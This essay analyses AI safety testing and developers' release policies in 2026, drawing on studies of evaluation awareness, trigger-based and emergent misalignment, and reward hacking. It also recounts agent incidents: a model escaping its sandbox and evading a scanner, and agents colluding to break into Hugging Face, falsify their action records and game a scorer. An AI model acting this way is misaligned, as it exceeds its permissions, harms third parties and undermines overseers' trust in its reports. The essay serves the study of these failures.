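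This is good evidence for part of the case for ordinary testing. If the inputs are realistic, a model's failure rates before release carry over to real use, at least roughly. The evidence covers only fairly common failures, since OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It also covers only part of real use, because the ChatGPT sample left out business customers, coding agents, and every conversation with an attached file.

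### Calculator hacking

During this period, OpenAI knew of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. It can mislead users about where an answer came from, but it requires no plan to avoid correction.

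Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before the real release. The old conversations only had to include the sort of request that brought out the behaviour in the new model, not the behaviour itself. The researchers call this limited evidence because it is a single success, found in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour.

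Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it roughly tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and its users were the same, any large difference from its real record had to come from the simulation. Most of the biggest errors, including this one, seem to have come from the simulation. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

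The same model apparently behaved very differently in similar conversations because of the software around it. The model need not have been acting strategically. Engineers can fix such a mismatch once they know about it, but here they found it by comparing the forecast with what happened after release.

Failure rates also changed while a single model was in use, and in the typical category they varied more during that time than between that model and its successor. Updates to the system instructions and other adjustments happened in the same weeks, so the researchers can't tell how much each contributed. Even so, a developer can test a model thoroughly and find a few weeks later that the results are out of date.

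Tools are the hardest part of real use to imitate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can depend on files and services that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would make the test realistic, but it could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. The team therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff.

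The simulator could look up what the tools had returned in the original task and in other tasks. It could also run some commands on a copy of the code from the right date, and it had read-only access to network services. A detector was then given one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without these aids, it picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the original tool results help less when the new model takes a different path, which is arguably when a new failure is most likely.

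The replays also stop after one new reply. In early experiments with ChatGPT conversations, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. One reply may be enough for chat, but it can't show a fault that builds up over several days of contact with the same person. Old conversations also can't include uses that only become possible with the new model. Even ordinary changes in what people ask make the forecasts less accurate. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

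### Reacting to a test without a plan

Another advantage of replays over most written tests is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. The traditional tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

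A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it while working. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on this. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

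The ability isn't specific to OpenAI's models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate how much transcripts looked like tests. For a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

A model could use this ability to scheme, but it could also react to a test without any plan. People often behave differently when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect), and most aren't trying to deceive anyone. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) draws this comparison and suggests how something similar might arise in a language model. It identifies neurons (small units in the network) involved in both recognising a test and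 refusing a request. If the two share a mechanism, a prompt that looks like a test could make a refusal more likely without the model considering what a tester wants to see.

Donnelly and colleagues built a clearer example by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took the input for a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. With no special instructions, the sign appeared in 91% of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in about 8% of its answers to real conversations. Adding the sign is a habit that depends on how the input looks, and it neither benefits the model nor hides anything harmful. Because the researchers trained the habit deliberately, the result shows that such a habit can exist, but not that ordinary training produces it. A harmful habit could depend on the same cues, and it might be hard to find, because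 none of the methods the researchers tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably detected when it recognized a test.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse in a test because it detects that its simulated actions have no real consequences. A tester who watches an agent wipe an obviously fake database might then overestimate the danger.

Other cases are harder to classify. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor its work. In one test, an early version of o3 was told not to use code. It considered using code anyway, decided that somebody would see, and obeyed. The example doesn't show that the model was pursuing a hidden goal, so it doesn't clearly count as scheming. But a model that follows a rule only because it believes someone is watching may break the rule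 when it believes nobody is. That's close to strategic behaviour, and the abilities that warning schemes measure are relevant to it.

Metagaming became more common while o3 was learning to solve hard problems, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

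How much this changes behaviour is still unclear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their answers. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so a test could make them look safer than they are. Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on documents that describe how safety tests work, and the models then scored better on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested. This result is the most awkward for ordinary testing, because the text gave no sign that anything was wrong.

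These results weaken one step in the case for ordinary testing. A model that hides nothing still behaves the same on the same input. But the signs that something is a test are part of the input, so a test and a real task may never give the model quite the same input. If a model deletes the wrong file in 1 of 100 real tasks but in only 1 of 1,000 tasks that look like tests, the tester will underestimate the failure rate tenfold. More tests of the same kind would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

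A model could score low on Google DeepMind's sixteen tests and still answer differently when a question looks like an exam, because the tests demand much more than that. Heidari and colleagues found an internal difference between test prompts and real conversations in all six of the open models they studied. The smallest has only seven billion parameters, and models of that size would probably fail the stealth tests. In the two models whose training they could follow, the difference was present before the stage that turns a model into an assistant.

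### Failures tied to a trigger

In the extreme case, a model misbehaves only when a certain trigger is present. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to do this on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early example, and found that the behaviour could survive safety training. More recent work shows that triggers can also form unintentionally.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, a known effect in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Developers have tried to prevent this by mixing good examples into the training data or training on them afterwards. These remedies seem to work on standard tests, so the researchers changed the test questions slightly to resemble the bad training data.

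In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on many harmless recipes and some poisoned fish recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22% of them when the system instructions asked for answers in a code-like format.

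Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt looked like code. A developer who saw only the standard test results would think the extra training had worked.

None of this takes skill at deception. The model passes the test because the test lacks the cue. GPT-4o had also failed most of the stealth tests in 2025. Nobody gave those tests to the retrained versions, but there's no obvious reason why learning from bad recipes would have made them stealthier. So a model can probably be below the threshold, pass ordinary tests and still be misaligned in some settings.

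The harm in these experiments was limited to bad answers in a chat, and the researchers describe their set-up as small and artificial. The remedies also helped, often removing the misbehaviour that appeared without a cue and making the rest less frequent. The worry is that any bad examples that slip into a large company's training data will be mixed with a great many good ones, which is the sort of mixture that produced hidden triggers in the experiments.

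In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model on risky financial advice, each time with a particular cue such as a date or a string of digits. The resulting misbehaviour was only weakly tied to the cue, so ordinary tests would have had some chance of finding it. But a different training method let the researchers confine the behaviour to its cue without weakening it.

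A tester who suspects a particular cue can check for it quickly, as with the fishing trip, but otherwise has to hope that the cue turns up by itself. Replaying real conversations helps with cues that are common in everyday use, and the replays would probably have included a few fishing trips. It helps much less with a cue that appears only in one company's private files or in a product that doesn't exist yet.

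## Were the agent incidents of 2026 deceptive, strategic or neither?

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are hard to classify as either simple mistakes, such as misreading a folder's name, or deception, such as faking good behaviour to avoid retraining. The models found ways around restrictions, in one case over several days, and often knew they were going beyond what they had been asked to do. But they made little effort to hide this from people.

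The words "strategic" and "non-strategic" conflate three questions that have different answers in these cases: whether the model planned what it did, whether it hid its conduct from its overseers, and whether earlier tests had revealed the behaviour.

### A model that kept trying

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's well-known unit distance conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and some of its staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model then failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had not captured, and that the company paused access to it.

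In one case, the model found a real improvement while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should have blocked the upload. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

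In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them. An automated scanner blocked the attempt, and the model found a way past the scanner. It said openly that it was doing this, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

Both cases clearly involved planning. In the first case, the model may have been honestly confused about where to post its contest entry, but that doesn't explain why it spent an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox. It posted the entry where anyone could see it. In the second case, it hid something from a piece of software but told the person in charge. That person could have stopped it if they were reading the comments, which is less likely in a session that lasts for days.

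The same model also made mistakes that seem non-strategic. Once, when its commands had frozen, it issued another that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. That command timed out before doing any damage.

OpenAI used the incidents to write new tests that put the model in situations like those where it had misbehaved. The company reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in real use. It also found one cause unrelated to motives. Its models got worse at remembering their instructions during long sessions, and training the model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer.

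The company also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed, including the attempt to stop every process, to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account.

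This result is fairly good support for the view that failures are discovered when a model isn't hiding them, since a small, monitored trial exposed the problem before any customer used the model. But it shows that tests designed for shorter tasks can miss what a model does over many hours. Tests built from past incidents close the gaps that OpenAI knows about, and the company accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

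Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but he thinks the company didn't fix the main problem, which is that the model put finishing its task ahead of following its instructions. He doubts that forgetfulness explains much of that behaviour. In his reading, most of the improvement came from catching bad attempts, and the model still had the same motive to make them. He accepts monitoring as one layer of defence around a model that is plausibly aligned. But if a developer keeps patching individual behaviours and the tendency remains, he expects a smarter model to get past the defences eventually.

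The published evidence doesn't show how far he is right. The replay measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not how many the model attempted, so it doesn't test his claim. The training seems to have reduced the attempts themselves, but OpenAI gives no figures. Mowshowitz also points out that these models escaped largely to report finished work, which is how people found out. If a model escaped for another reason and told nobody, the case might be missing from the record.

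### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and between 11 and 13 July roughly 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained control of parts of its live systems and downloaded private code and data.

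Around 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had also trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. When agents couldn't succeed honestly, they looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject the answers. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and passed.

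Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had the reasoning of 100 agents classified, all from the hour when most agents joined. About 60 were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or records of other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

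The agents planned extensively. They divided the work among themselves, appointed coordinators and agreed on rules for vetoing one another's actions. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to ruin their own chance of passing.

The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found strong evidence that agents knew they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. This contradicts early press coverage in Fortune (2026), which reported in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part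 in it.

### Hidden from whom?

At least a fifth of the agents the investigators reviewed showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% managed to falsify small parts of it, apparently to test the technique. When agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

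The signs that the agents wanted to deceive people are much weaker. In the clearest examples, agents attached bland descriptions to harmful files they sent to Hugging Face, which would have misled the victim of the attack rather than their developer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. The agents also wrote down their intentions freely, and OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitor it now uses to read such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

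None of this means the agents were open. Between three and six of them considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task.

The investigation covered too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to search and summarise it. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Their searches could also have missed a few much clearer cases of deception.

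The agents knew what they were doing, and OpenAI certainly didn't intend them to pass impossible tests by cheating, so they were scheming by Phuong and colleagues' definition if they also acted covertly. That depends on whether hiding something from a scoring program counts as acting covertly. If it does, many of them were scheming, or at least preparing to.

The agents' conduct seems strategic, but mostly not scheming in the sense that worries the designers of warning schemes. They tried to hide things from the scorer to get a better score, not to protect a goal from being trained away. That is close to Carlsmith's reward-seeker, though a pure reward-seeker wouldn't give up its own score to help others, as agents did here. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings, which may explain the difference.

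### What OpenAI and its testers already knew

The pre-release tests had given no warning about the long-running model, but OpenAI had plenty of signs before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach the files its task required and tried to get online through a shared internal service. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on that service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed part of this.

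On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service knocked it offline, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator-level control of it. The company repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some could have prompted an earlier response.

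Ordinary monitoring did pick up the behaviour, but the response failed, somewhat as it did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

The break-in also happened during a test. People usually argue for testing on the assumption that developers can watch a model fail without anyone getting hurt, but this test harmed another company.

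METR (2026), an outside tester, reported on 26 June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also observed substantial situational awareness, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

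METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. It also said it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the break-in, was more pessimistic. In a post on Planned Obsolescence giving her personal view, she called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last.

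Tests aimed at deception found less cause for concern. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its 9 July assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The assessment found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. According to the trade publication Forkast, the model mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer explains that the drop could mean the model recognised fewer tests or more often recognised a test without saying so. METR (2026) had also judged, in a progress report for June, that it would be very hard for current models to fool monitors.

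Apollo Research's finding compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other models on one kind of risk, so the break-in doesn't refute it. But anyone who took the finding to mean that the model was safe to run would have been badly misled. Reports of ordinary misbehaviour were the more useful warning. OpenAI had already described the model as sometimes "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals".

These tests also covered only the model behind about 5% of the agents. The research model was never meant for release, so a scheme that tests models before release would not have tested it. Neither model seems to have a published score on Google DeepMind's sixteen tests, so it is unclear whether they were below the stealth threshold. The research model might well have done better on the situational awareness tests than the models of 2025, since its agents repeatedly noticed what was limiting them and found ways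 to remove it.

| Case | Did it involve planning? | Did it involve concealment from overseers? | Did earlier tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest entry | Yes | No | No; earlier models gave up |
| Attempt to get private solutions | Yes | From a scanner, but not from the user | No |
| Command to stop every process | No sign of it | No sign of it | It came up in a replay |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes, by hundreds of agents together | Often from software, rarely from people | Partly; OpenAI had seen similar conduct for weeks |

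### Persistence as a warning sign

Critics of warning schemes can fairly say that agents broke into a real company without the kind of deception the schemes look for. The broad claim assumes that people will notice and correct other kinds of misbehaviour in time. The break-in counts against that assumption, because people at OpenAI noticed and it still happened. It isn't a clear counterexample to the broad claim, since nobody has shown that the models were below the threshold. The harm was also well short of the billion-dollar losses Barrett and colleagues had in mind.

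Defenders can reply that the agents needed abilities earlier models lacked. They had to find unknown flaws in software, work together and, above all, keep going. When earlier models met the same sort of barrier as the long-running model, they stopped. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent reason during the ExploitGym tests, the more likely the agent was to join the message board.

Persistence can make misconduct more common even if a model's inclinations stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent stuck on a task has a 1% chance each hour of trying something forbidden. The chance that it ever does so is 1% if it gives up after an hour, but about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if it keeps going for 50 hours.

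The inclination probably changed, though. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Some training tasks couldn't be done as intended, and agents that found a forbidden way to do them still earned a reward. The model was therefore learning both to keep going and to cross boundaries when it got stuck, and a measure of persistence alone would have missed the second.

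It might also raise too many alarms. Developers want agents that can work for days, so every useful model would soon be over the threshold. Equally persistent models can also behave very differently depending on how they are set up. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that the company uses in its products. This doesn't remove Mowshowitz's worry, because the tendency returns when the instructions are missing.

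A better test would combine the two. Testers could give a model a task that it can't finish within the rules, allow it more and more time, and record whether it stops and reports the problem or breaks them. They would have to contain the model much better than OpenAI did in July. OpenAI has since built a test of whether models attack outside systems during ExploitGym, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses a related honeypot, a staged temptation to misbehave. Such tests measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Google DeepMind's framework considers a model's tendencies only once the model reaches the stealth threshold, but the agents at OpenAI did their damage without needing much stealth against people.

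## What do developers and regulators use to catch the failures that deception tests leave out?

Google DeepMind leaves careless errors to its other safety practices. That is safe only if those practices catch the errors and somebody can stop or limit the release. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o showed that a warning alone isn't enough.

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, METR counted nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. These conditions apply when a model gains a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards ready, and a model that only makes bad mistakes doesn't meet them. Cohere's policy is unusual in covering ordinary faults such as insecure code, but it is the only one of the twelve with neither kind of condition.

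### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on its own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Google DeepMind's stealth level, by contrast, depends only on a system's abilities.

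The threshold covers systems directed towards sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently". "Inadvertently" more naturally refers to how a system might acquire the goal of sabotage, for instance through a flaw in its training, than to accidents. An agent that misreads a folder's name has no such goal. Anthropic also reserves "catastrophic" for extreme cases, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a hospital's lost records would fall outside the policy anyway.

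Anthropic assumes that irreversible sabotage will generally go unnoticed. That makes sense for tampering with the next model's training, but it doesn't carry over to accidents, since people can notice a deleted database at once and still be unable to recover it.

Anthropic requires broader evidence than the threshold alone calls for. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than before. In it, Anthropic must include tests of alignment as well as ability, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic therefore examines how even its weaker models tend to behave, which Google DeepMind's acceptance rule doesn't require.

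Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A new model that was equally capable but more careless wouldn't trigger one, although Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model. This gap could matter because a new model can behave worse than the one it replaces, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

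Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version promises a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* defends the change by arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't keep. That defence is reasonable, but under the current policy a bad result has no automatic consequence.

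### Meta

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, added a section on loss of control. Meta concentrates on two ways of losing control: people can no longer judge a model's safety before release, or they can no longer monitor it in use.

In one of Meta's scenarios, a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in deployment. This can happen without deception, as it did with OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking. But the abilities Meta lists for this scenario are recognising an evaluation and adapting to it, so Meta's tests cover only part of the scenario.

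Meta starts with fairly simple checkpoints. A model reaches one if it can do any of the following:

- consistently finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours
- change its performance selectively in a test designed to bring this out
- carry out a main task and a conflicting side task together without doing the main task much worse.

A model that reaches none of them needs no specific safeguards against loss of control. One that reaches any of them faces harder tests, including tests of how it tends to behave. Meta's illustrative figures for acceptable results are at least 40% on MASK, which tests honesty, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. If the second score is the share of staged situations where the model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and pass.

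The two-hour checkpoint means that Meta's scheme doesn't rely only on detecting deception. Even METR's lower estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows the model to fail half the time, was well above two hours. The strongest models probably reach this checkpoint now, even if they are bad at hiding things. Meta would then test them for dishonesty and misalignment, but not necessarily for carelessness.

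Meta plans to cover carelessness in a separate document, a model spec that describes how its models should behave. The spec will cover honesty, following instructions and reasonable care. Meta will then test its frontier models against the spec and publish the results. An agent that deletes files without checking would presumably do badly on care. Meta sets no score at which it must hold a model back, though managers may consider factors outside the framework.

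### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the abilities the company tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta uses much the same list and defines a net new outcome as one that couldn't already happen, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.

Accidents tend to fail the condition that a danger be new. The CrowdStrike outage happened without any AI, so a similar outage caused by an AI agent would arguably not be new. The condition can therefore exclude an old danger that AI makes more common. The severity condition excludes still more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves lesser harms to the rest of the company's safety work.

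In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and reward.

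The monitor first uses detectors to read the model's internal activity, then passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Only the last comes close to scheming, and the monitor can flag a destructive command whatever the reason for it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

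By November, OpenAI had extended the approach to model releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to staff use, and another before public release. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for the model's abilities and access. These reviews cover failures without deception, at least in principle.

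GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a behavioural result can block a release. According to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision to pull the model as "normal course". If that's right, OpenAI has a working release test for faults other than dangerous abilities. But the public accounts don't include the passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether the next model meets the same standard.

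| Policy | Does it cover failures without deception? | Must a bad result on them block release? | What happens after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly; alignment tests, but only catastrophic harm | No; executives decide | New Risk Reports continue to cover the model |
| Meta | Yes, through tests against its model spec | No fixed score | An updated report after a major incident or a move to wider access |
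| OpenAI | Yes, through its stage reviews and monitoring | It can; no published score | Monitoring in most settings |

### Safety cases before training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies write a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior managers would review the case and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be held responsible for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

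Some of the proposal deals with causes of non-strategic failure. OpenAI wants developers to fix training tasks that reward cheating, and to penalise models that exploit their test environments. That should reduce false reports and overreach. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, and set levels at which this blocks progress. The other companies' policies mostly lack blocking levels for behaviours.

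According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not use by staff or public release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Even so, thezvi thinks these measures would be much better than current practice if they were real and fully carried out, though he isn't sure they would be enough.

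A safety case for training also can't simply carry over to deployment, because a safety case holds only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A sandbox with no internet connection is a very different context from a customer's database.

### Rules in the EU and California

Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires developers that sign the code to define tiers of risk in terms of a model's abilities. They "may additionally" use its propensities. The Code also lists propensities, but a developer can apparently satisfy this measure without setting a limit on any of them.

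California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the duty to comply, California could hold a company to a commitment to hold back any model that fails a test of careless deletion, but only if the company included that commitment in its framework.

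The law also provides for incident reporting, which can reveal failures that testing missed. A report comes too late to stop the release that caused the incident, but it may prevent another incident. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a hidden security flaw, like the login error described earlier, might do no visible harm for months.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the California and EU rules. The framework covers models the company has released, and internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. It doesn't clearly cover an internal agent that wrecks a system by accident while its overseers watch. OpenAI's own monitoring should catch such a case, so here the company's voluntary measures go further than the document it wrote for regulators.

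### Should the deception scheme stay narrow?

A developer could keep its deception scheme unchanged and add a separate release test for other failures. It could instead track more abilities, such as working unaided for days. Or it could set precautions according to what a model has access to and how much harm it could do, regardless of the cause.

One argument for a narrow scheme is that it gives specialists in deception more time to study each model it flags. Suppose a company releases 20 models a year and its specialists have 100 weeks of working time. They could spend 50 weeks on each model if the scheme flagged two, but only five if a wider scheme flagged all 20. Ordinary testing can't find a well-hidden plan, which is a good reason to reserve the specialists for that work.

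A narrow trigger should also be clearer than one that combines several conditions. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts a dispute from February 2026, when safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. The model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were due only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model hadn't shown. Long-range autonomy was still on OpenAI's list of research topics in 2025, so the safeguards depended on an ability the company was still learning to measure.

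A clear trigger doesn't help much, though, if it measures the wrong thing. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common capability limits for the industry, with proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. It wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity gives an exact number, but Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether an agent checks for a backup before it deletes something.

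The main danger of a narrow scheme is that no team takes responsibility for a failure. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one team at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand it. Splitting deception and carelessness between two groups could create more gaps like this, especially since many incidents are hard to classify at first. An agent's false report might be sent to either group, or each group might assume the other is handling it.

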